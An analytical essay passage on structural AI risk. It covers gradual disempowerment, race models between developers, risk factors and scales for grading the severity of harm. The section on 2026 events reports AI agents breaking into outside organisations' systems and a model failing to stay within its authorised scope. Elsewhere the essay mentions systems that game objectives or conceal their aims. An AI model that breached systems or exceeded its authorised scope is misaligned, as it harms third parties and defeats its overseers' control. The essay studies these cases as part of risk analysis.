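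Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the three perspectives by what would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, that is a malicious person's motives or access, and for an accident, an engineer's competence or caution. In a structural case, changing one agent's behaviour would have little effect on the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

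AI can make war more likely by changing the incentives states face. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to know how plausible this scenario is.

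Existing structures also affect how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which early commentators had blamed, had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

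However, this crash does not look structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because one engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have prevented it. The pressure would still have remained and might have led to a similar crash later. Whether the cause counts as structural therefore depends on whether we are explaining one crash or a pattern of crashes.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective for analysing any risk, including misuse and accidents. On this view, one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Shah and colleagues instead list structural risk as a category beside misuse and misalignment, so it should be expected to overlap with them. But the essay also describes some risks that need neither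 malice nor incompetence, and a separate category is easier to defend for these.

### How reasonable decisions can remove human control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a risk of this kind. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society even if AI capabilities don't jump suddenly and AI systems don't coordinate to seize power.

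Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyers earn money from their own work.

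Imagine that the coffee companies start to automate. Applied to them, the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would run roughly as follows:

1. One company lets an AI system choose its suppliers and investments because the system makes better and faster decisions than the managers. The company can copy the system for the price of computing power, while a new manager needs years of training.
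2. Competitors that require human approval for every decision fall behind. They either hand over control as well or go out of business.
3. Other industries do the same. Workers earn a smaller share of total income, so their spending has less influence on what companies produce. Strikes lose their force because AI systems can do the work.
4. People and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. This makes it harder to put humans back in charge.
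5. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages, and have less reason to represent their citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to oppose rules that would slow the process down.

This sequence can occur without anyone in it wanting the result and without any AI system disobeying its owner. A coffee company that refused to automate would fail at the second step, and the others would continue without it. The cause is therefore structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

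Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may stay rich but lose their share of economic influence. Suppose an economy spends 100 units a year and people direct 70 of them. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people direct 140, ordinary economic statistics would show a boom and people could buy twice as much, but their share would have fallen from 70% to 14%. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction, and they count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall.

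Critch and Russell's production web of automated companies follows a similar course. Critch and Russell add that once these companies can meet all of one another's needs, neither what they produce nor what they consume gives them an incentive to protect people.

The production web is not a pure case of structural risk, because its software has learned objectives that leave out human survival. One could therefore blame misalignment, since software that really served the companies' shareholders would presumably not use up the oxygen they breathe. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A system that faithfully served the owners of a coffee company would still recommend automating at the second step, since the company would otherwise go bankrupt. But faithful systems might also warn all the owners where this was leading and help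 them agree on limits. How much risk would remain after individual systems were aligned depends largely on whether owners could reach such agreements, and neither paper settles that.

### Slow causes can have sudden and severe effects

These stories take years to unfold, and the labour-market effects that Bengio and colleagues report are modest so far. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a distinction that helps test whether structural causes produce only slow or moderate harm.

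A *decisive* existential risk, in her terms, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. The usual example is a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* existential risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until another event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government will struggle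 to manage a long power cut if citizens no longer believe its announcements. Eventually a modest shock is enough to cause collapse, which Kasirzadeh compares to a glass that holds under increasing pressure and then shatters.

In this scenario, limited disruptions build up slowly and end in a sudden, existential collapse. An analyst who rated the disruptions one by one could call them all moderate and never consider the collapse. A severity rating therefore has to cover the final harm as well as the damage at each step.

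"Accumulative" and "structural" mean different things. Some of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario are misuse, including bioterrorism. A structural cause can also lead to a single decisive event. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, mistrust might build up for years before a war that lasts hours. Darius and colleagues give examples of both sudden and slow harm: a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run electricity grid could suddenly black out a large area, while social media recommendation algorithms can contribute to polarisation over many years. Gradual disempowerment could become existential without any final shock.

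Structural harm therefore need not be slow or moderate, though the scenarios do not establish how probable the severe outcomes are. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues make their scenarios look more plausible than they are. He argues that they model only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out the conflict and organised resistance to be expected from people losing their jobs and political influence. People also react to what they *expect* a technology to do, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can start a run on it. Opposition could therefore begin long before AI systems could displace most workers.

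Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because the pressures reinforce one another: people might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies would use their economic power to influence the state. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. Jedlička is right that neither explains why resistance would keep failing across many countries and decades. This is a good reason to consider their scenarios less likely, but a weaker reason to expect mild outcomes. Jedlička suggests that the most consequential disruptions may come from social conflict provoked by people's expectations of advanced AI.

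### Does "structural" mean that nobody is responsible?

Another objection is that "structural" is a label for whatever remains when an analyst finds neither a malicious person nor a faulty machine. Critch and Russell come close to using it this way when they describe their first type of risk, diffusion of responsibility, as a hedge in case their other five types do not cover everything. Such a category gives an analyst little guidance on what to do, and it can excuse people who deserve blame.

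One commenter on the *Clarifications* essay objects to calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers must have realised that turning off the brake would probably make the car less safe. Calling the crash structural could also hide their choice. Another commenter offers a scale from law: intent, side effects that a person knows will follow, recklessness, negligence, and accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Several of these fall between misuse and innocent error. A company that removes human oversight despite clear warnings may be reckless, even if its competitors are doing the same.

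Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test partly answers the objection that the category only collects risks that fit nowhere else. To call a risk structural, an analyst must show that it would persist if any one participant behaved differently, and failing to find a culprit is not enough to show this. The test still allows a participant to be blamed for adding to a danger that would have existed anyway.

The test depends on who counts as a participant. No single coffee company can stop the race to automate, but a government that required human approval for certain decisions in every company might. Responsibility for a structural risk therefore falls largely on those who can change the rules for everyone. Critch and Russell make a similar point about lead in food. A person can't notice the amount in one meal, but small amounts from many meals can slowly damage mental health. A regulator can prevent this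 by setting standards for all producers, without first finding out whose food harmed whom.

This answer works less well between countries. Within a country, courts and agencies can enforce rules that companies accept only reluctantly, provided the regulators have enough money and expertise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that states have no comparable authority above them. An agreement on AI would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, ways to monitor them and credible penalties. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that governments can sometimes make such agreements work, at least for a while. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.

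## Are competitive pressure and other amplifiers causes?

Companies and states that cannot hold one another to an agreement often compete instead, and nearly every account of AI risk includes competition. Writers disagree about how to classify it. Slattery and colleagues list it among the risks in their Repository, while Grey and Segerie treat it as one of five amplifiers of every kind of risk.

| Amplifier | How it raises the risk | An example Grey and Segerie give |
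|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Being first pays so well that developers spend less time on safety | Firms adopted high-speed trading algorithms before markets had adequate circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading in a crash |
| Accidents | Well-meaning people make errors that nobody catches in time | A missing hyphen in guidance code destroyed the Mariner 1 spacecraft |
| Indifference | A company knows that its product does harm and keeps selling it | Ford calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's fuel tank would cost less than a recall |
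| Collective action problems | Everyone would gain from a safeguard, but each prefers that others pay for it | A country benefits when others restrict dangerous capabilities but wants to keep its own |
| Unpredictability | AI systems gain abilities before anyone has prepared for them | Forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition maths problems a year later; it scored 50.3% |

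Race dynamics and collective action problems are closely related. In a race, a company falls behind by being careful. A collective action problem can exist without a race, for instance when every company would benefit from shared security research but none wants to fund it.

Unpredictability differs from the other four because it describes what people know rather than what they do. It adds to the danger only by leaving them unprepared. The evidence for it is also weaker than Grey and Segerie suggest. They write that forecasters kept underestimating progress after the surprise of 2022, but their own figures show that Jacob Steinhardt, the professor who ran the forecasting contest, did not consistently do so. The 2023 result on the maths problems fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had thought a higher score more likely than not.

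Grey and Segerie describe a separate route from racing to each of the three causes:

- **Misuse.** Powerful systems reach malicious people before developers have secured them. Language models that could write malware and misinformation became widely available in 2022 and 2023, ahead of strong countermeasures.
- **Misalignment.** Developers have less time for alignment research and testing, so they are more likely to release a system that games its objective or conceals its aims.
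- **Structural risk.** Organisations build AI into finance and infrastructure before society has adapted to it, as with the trading algorithms in the table.

### Measuring a condition by removing it

The philosopher Toby Ord calls conditions of this kind existential risk factors in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates his definition: a risk factor is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one.

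Ord measures a risk factor by imagining the world without it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview, he asks how much the total existential risk over the coming century would fall if somebody could press a button and rule out war between great powers. In symbols, the contribution of a factor F is

P(existential catastrophe in the world as it is) − P(existential catastrophe in the same world without F).

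Ord puts the total risk at about one in six and guesses that removing great power war would eliminate a tenth of it. Great power war therefore contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. One can also ask how much the total would rise if the factor got worse.

The main attraction of this measure is that it works just as well for direct risks. Ord thinks the risk from asteroids is far below 1%, so someone who makes a great power war less likely may do more for humanity's survival than someone who tracks asteroids. The same thing can also be both a direct risk and a risk factor. Ord estimates that climate change has about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that it contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, mostly by straining governments and international relations.

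He thinks the idea is useful but also dangerous. Almost anything people already value, such as better education, can be described as reducing some risk, so everyone has an excuse to carry on with their favourite cause. He is also sceptical of scenarios that require two rare disasters at once. If each has a probability of one in 100 and they are independent, the probability of both is one in 10,000. This objection does not apply to competition between AI developers, because that competition is already under way.

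Suppose one person gives priority to AI because it poses the largest direct risk, and another to nuclear war because it is also a risk factor. *A critique of The Precipice* finds no clear, non-arbitrary way for Ord's framework to settle their disagreement. Ord's subtraction does settle it in principle, since both people can ask how much total risk would disappear without each danger. In practice, they would be subtracting one guess about an unprecedented event from another, and the critics doubt that even experts can estimate such probabilities reliably.

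### A race that rewards cutting safety

Explaining why sensible competitors would let competition reduce safety is harder than claiming that it does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built a small mathematical model to explain this in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends their work, sets the model out as follows.

Each competitor i has a capability cᵢ, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

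scoreᵢ = cᵢ − sᵢ

and whoever has the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every competitor with a payoff of 0, no matter who caused it.

Suppose that two companies are in a race. Company A has a capability of 0.9 and company B has 0.6, both know this, and s is the probability of avoiding disaster. Each company values winning safely at 1 and the other company winning safely at 0.5.

1. Without a rival, A would choose complete safety (s = 1), since it would win anyway.
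2. With B in the race, suppose A chooses s = 0.8. Its score is 0.1. B can beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. If B lets A win, it can expect only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B takes the gamble.
3. A can prevent this only by going faster. At s = 0.6 its score is 0.3, and B would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win. B can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting A win, so it no longer gains by cutting further.

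A can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.6, so the chance of disaster is at least 40%, even though neither company is reckless. If both companies could commit to letting A win with complete safety, A's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and B's from 0.3 to 0.5.

More generally, let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and e the amount a company loses by coming second (here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5). When Δ is smaller than e, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is at most Δ/e, so the chance of disaster is at least 1 − Δ/e. A closer race is more dangerous. If B's capability rose to 0.8, this minimum would rise from 40% to 80%. Sharing the benefits reduces the danger. If coming second were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, A would not need to cut safety at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more competitors and, more surprisingly,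 when competitors know more about one another's capabilities.

These results depend on the assumptions that safety work always slows development, that there is a single race, that no regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and that a disaster harms everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes the last assumption. In its model, companies that skip safety work save money and develop faster, but they alone bear the risk they create. This gives a careful company some protection from careless ones that it wouldn't have if a disaster harmed everyone.

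In the worked example, a severe enough disaster would make the companies slow down. If each company's payoff from a disaster were −1 instead of 0, B would do better to let A win with complete safety, because B can win only by being less safe than A. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches the opposite result: competitors race however large the shared catastrophe is. Whether a larger disaster deters a competitor depends largely on whether it thinks its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. If it expects others to cause the disaster anyway, the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait.

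*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies a similar point to states. It disputes the view, held by people who favour racing, that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that a state which races sacrifices safety, probably overestimates what it would gain by winning, and makes its opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, racing is partly a mistake that governments could correct, and better information about the risks would help more than the prisoner's dilemma model suggests.

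### Where accidents and competition belong

Amplifiers can count as causes under standard vocabulary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a common definition of a risk source as an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. A race between developers harms nobody by itself, but it qualifies as a risk source in combination with a dangerous model.

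Competitive pressure could also be classed as a vulnerability, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines as any factor that makes people or systems more susceptible to a hazard. In the paper's example of a data leak through an outside supplier, choosing a more trustworthy supplier reduces the hazard, keeping suppliers out of certain rooms reduces exposure, and encrypting the data reduces vulnerability. Competition between AI developers is hard to classify as only a vulnerability because it can increase all three at once, leading to more powerful models, wider access and weaker defences.

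The Atlas's treatment of accidents conflicts with its source. Grey and Segerie take their account of accidents from Shah and colleagues, who count mistakes as a separate risk area. Like them, Grey and Segerie contrast accidents with misuse and misalignment, which makes an accident a cause. For example, the error in Mariner 1's code destroyed the spacecraft without amplifying some other danger to it.

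The disagreement arises partly because the word "accident" covers two situations. When Shah and colleagues' agent overloads a power line, the mistake itself does the harm, so it is a cause. When an engineer's typing error gives a system the wrong objective or leaves a server open to thieves, it makes misalignment or misuse more likely, and Grey and Segerie are right to call it an amplifier. Separating human error in development from an AI system's mistakes in use would remove most of the disagreement.

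Indifference could be split the same way. A company that neglects its security makes misuse by others more likely, whereas one that keeps selling a product it knows to be addictive itself does the harm. Critch and Russell accordingly list wilful indifference among their six types of risk.

Competition is harder to classify because its role changes with the harm. In a world with a single developer, a malicious person could still use AI to make a weapon, and the developer could still train a misaligned system. Competition makes both more likely. But it explains most of what happened to the coffee companies that had to automate or go bankrupt, and it is a large part of the structural cause of gradual disempowerment. Slattery and colleagues therefore have good reason to give competitive dynamics an entry in the Repository, where experts have since rated it like any other risk, and Grey and Segerie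 have good reason to keep it separate.

### Counting the same disaster twice

If a list of causes includes both the sources of harm and a condition that worsens them, adding up the list counts some harms twice. Imagine 100 possible futures, ten of which end in disaster. Misalignment causes five of the disasters, misuse causes four and a structural process causes one. Suppose that six of the ten would not have happened without a race between developers: four of the misalignment disasters, one of the misuse disasters and the structural one. The invented figures are as follows:

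| Entry in the list | Disasters that removing it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | 5 |
| Misuse | 4 |
| Structural risk | 1 |
| Race between developers | 6 |
| Sum | 16 |

There are only ten disasters, so the sum counts six of them twice. Each entry correctly answers what would happen if that item alone were removed, and Ord says explicitly that such answers need not add up to the whole. The answers also change as people act on them. If researchers solved misalignment completely, five disasters would remain, and ending the race would then prevent two of them instead of six.

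An analyst could avoid the error by leaving competition off the list, but the list would then omit the item whose removal prevents the most disasters, and one that governments and companies can act on directly. Grey and Segerie use the pharmaceutical industry as an example. Drug companies compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, yet they rarely compete by cutting safety. Regulators refuse drugs without extensive trials, courts make companies pay for harm, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. The companies still compete, but none can get ahead by skipping the trials. An equivalent rule for AI would reduce misuse, misalignment and structural harm together, without anyone needing to predict which would occur.

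An analyst can get both benefits by keeping two lists, one of causes to add up and one of conditions to change. Both lists fit Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios. The cause identifies the scenario, and competition changes the probability, and sometimes the damage, of many scenarios at once.

### Do companies change safety decisions because of competitors?

This would matter little if competition did not affect what developers do. Two sets of decisions in 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether it does.

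In February, the AI company Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep its models' risks at an acceptable level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

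The new policy makes some of Anthropic's precautions depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors in question can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them. This is close to the race model, in which the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

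Still, two things weaken the revision as evidence for the effect of competition. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expected. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals: its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

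Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old promise had an escape clause, which already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Competition had therefore changed what the company promised about the future more than what it was doing at the time. The explanation itself also calls for caution, because a company that wants to keep selling its products benefits from the argument that stopping would be irresponsible. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, but that a company which believes in it should push harder for regulation.

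A few months later, both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

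Dropping a release costs a company more than delaying it by a few weeks. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had decided in September to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic had launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, only six days earlier. If the report is accurate, competitive pressure does not always override safety.

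These decisions do not refute the race model, but they suggest which version of it applies. The companies paused after their own systems had attacked outsiders or failed internal tests, and a developer whose product does that can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The risk was at least partly personal, as in *To regulate or not*, so caution served the company's own interest. A catastrophe that gave no warning and would strike every developer equally would not create the same incentive, so the pauses of 2026 are little evidence of how companies would behave when facing one.

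The companies' leaders evidently think that competition still constrains them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to slowing down alone, which would have put it much further behind its competitors.

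## How is the severity of harm measured?

Harms differ in how many people they affect, how badly each person suffers, how large an area they cover, how long they last, how quickly they arrive and whether they are reversible. The race models omit these differences because they represent disaster as a single outcome with a single payoff.

An analyst who measures only how many people are harmed and for how long can miss how badly each person is harmed. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid makes a mistake, and 10 million people lose electricity for an hour. A similar mistake elsewhere leaves 6,000 people without electricity for ten weeks in winter. Both power cuts add up to about 10 million person-hours. The short one is an inconvenience for most people, but the long one may kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment.

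Speed and reversibility affect what people can do about a harm. A hospital that could treat 500 injured people over a year might not cope if they all arrived in one night. Engineers can repair a power line, but they can't reverse the death of a patient during the outage. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the EU's Code of Practice includes both properties among its factors for identifying systemic risks, along with whether a harm sets off others.

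### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by scope (the size of the population at risk) and severity (how badly that population would suffer). His "severity" is narrower than the usual sense of the word because it leaves out the number of people. Probability is a third variable, which his grid of scope and severity does not show.

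| Scope | Imperceptible: barely noticeable | Endurable: significant harm, but quality of life is not completely ruined | Crushing: death, or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal: one person | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local: one region or distinct group | Congestion from one extra vehicle | A recession in one country | Genocide |
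| Global: all or much of humanity | Global warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational: many generations | Loss of one species of beetle | A dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational: all or almost all future generations | Loss of one original Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | **Existential risk** |

Besides extinction, Bostrom's existential cell includes three other outcomes: humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it with good prospects but later ruins them. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could fit either of the first two, depending on whether its technology kept advancing.

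Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), used a smaller grid, with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). Existential risks were those that were both global and terminal. Ageing would have belonged in the same cell because it kills everyone now alive, even though people have children before they die and humanity continues. According to *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, this is why Bostrom later added generations to the grid.

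The essay also separates area from duration, which Bostrom combines on one axis. If rising seas covered the Maldives, every later generation of Maldivians would be without their country, but most of the world would keep theirs. An analyst using Bostrom's grid would have to call this loss either local, which omits its duration, or pan-generational, which omits its limited area.

### Why permanent loss gets special weight

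Bostrom uses a thought experiment by another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second would kill 83 million more. If we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity could have a very long future.

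Bostrom estimates how much would be lost:

1. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life.
2. If each life lasts about 100 years, this is 10¹⁶ lives.
3. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or 100 million.

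This is the smallest of his estimates. If future minds mostly run on computers and spread through space, he gets at least 10⁵² lives.

The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they exist yet. Bostrom acknowledges that moral philosophers disagree about such assumptions. Someone who thinks we have no reason to bring future people into existence would say that the second war is worse by 83 million deaths, not by 10¹⁶ missing lives.

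Grey and Segerie give a reason for special caution that holds even for somebody who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic about the value of future people. After most disasters, survivors find out what went wrong and improve their safeguards, but nobody can do so after an existential catastrophe. This is a good argument for acting in advance, but it doesn't establish how much worse such a catastrophe would be than a recoverable one.

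The severity of a harm depends on how much is lost as well as whether the loss can be reversed. Bostrom, for example, classes the burning of a Picasso painting as imperceptible, even though the loss is permanent.

### Scales for engineers and incident databases

Engineers graded the severity of harm long before anyone applied the idea to AI. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has four severity categories. A harm belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's conditions.

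| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
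| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The top severity category starts at one death and has no upper limit, so a fatal car crash and human extinction would get the same grade. This is reasonable for vehicle designers, who already have to treat a single death as the worst kind of result, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to prevent a crash or a pandemic. The categories also leave out harm to rights and political institutions.

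*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes three levels of severity. An AI *incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights or legal obligations, or damages property, communities or the environment. A *serious incident* involves a death or a more severe form of these harms. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. The same flood could therefore be a disaster in a poor village but not in a rich city.

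Both of the power cuts described earlier are incidents because they disrupted critical infrastructure. Disruption makes an incident serious only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the valley's electricity came back after ten weeks. The longer power cut would therefore have to count as serious for another reason, such as a resident's death. If the valley also needed outside help to cope, the power cut would be a disaster.

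Perset and Aranda set no numerical thresholds and leave each country to decide what counts as serious. They list 11 dimensions of harm, including geographic scale, reversibility and recurrence, but do not say how to score or combine them. A later paper, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, has 29 criteria for reporting an incident.

Perset and Aranda define a "hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. They list "hazard" and "incident" among possible levels of severity, although the difference between them is whether the harm has happened. A stolen pathogen design that nobody has used is only a hazard, but it could do far more damage than an incident in which a delivery robot bruises someone's foot. They partly solve this with a separate term, "serious AI hazard", for events that could lead to serious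 incidents or disasters.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that classifies harm from AI systems by its kind and by whether it happened. Tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, is material, so others can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological distress, usually can't be observed directly. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, meaning the same fault could do harm later.

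The framework does not measure severity, which Hoffmann and Frase left for future work. In their version for the AI Incident Database, scraped skin and the deaths of 346 people in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes both count as tangible harms. Grading severity would be difficult, since CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths but often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might see only an inconvenience, while others might say that the referee suffered emotional distress.

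MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model reads the reports of each incident and assigns the levels. MIT says that the model's ratings match experts' ratings about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, but the article supporting this had not yet been published. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a user cannot distinguish a minor harm from one that nobody reported. Because the tracker grades incidents individually, it also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

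The 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Grey and Segerie reproduce a chart from it in which ovals represent the threats and one axis shows the geographic extent of their consequences. The placement and size of the ovals are qualitative. The chart shows which threats RAND expects to have wider effects, but it does not give numbers of deaths, and its scenarios are only examples.

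### How many people make a catastrophe?

"Catastrophic" is the top grade on several of these scales, but its meaning varies widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets a much lower threshold for the term than most researchers do.

| Source | What counts as catastrophic | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A death or permanent total disability | 1 |
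| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | 50 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of experts | More than 1 million deaths | 1 million |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order | Several million |
| Grey and Segerie | Harm affecting about 10% of the world's population | 830 million |

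Among the definitions written for AI, the highest threshold (830 million) is about 16.6 million times the lowest (50). Part of this gap arises because Grey and Segerie count people *affected*, while California counts deaths and serious injuries. But the survey's threshold, which covers only deaths, is still 20,000 times California's.

Grey and Segerie do not consistently apply their threshold of 10% of humanity. They write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions of people", but a few million people are less than 0.1% of humanity. One of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system. Only China and India have more than 10% of the world's population, so an attack confined to any other country would not meet the threshold. The 10% figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

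These differences can make forecasters seem to disagree about risk when they only define catastrophe differently. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill 10,000 people in the next decade, and a 1% chance that one will kill 2 million. If one uses California's threshold and the other uses the survey's, the first will report at least a 20% chance of catastrophe and the second will report 1%.

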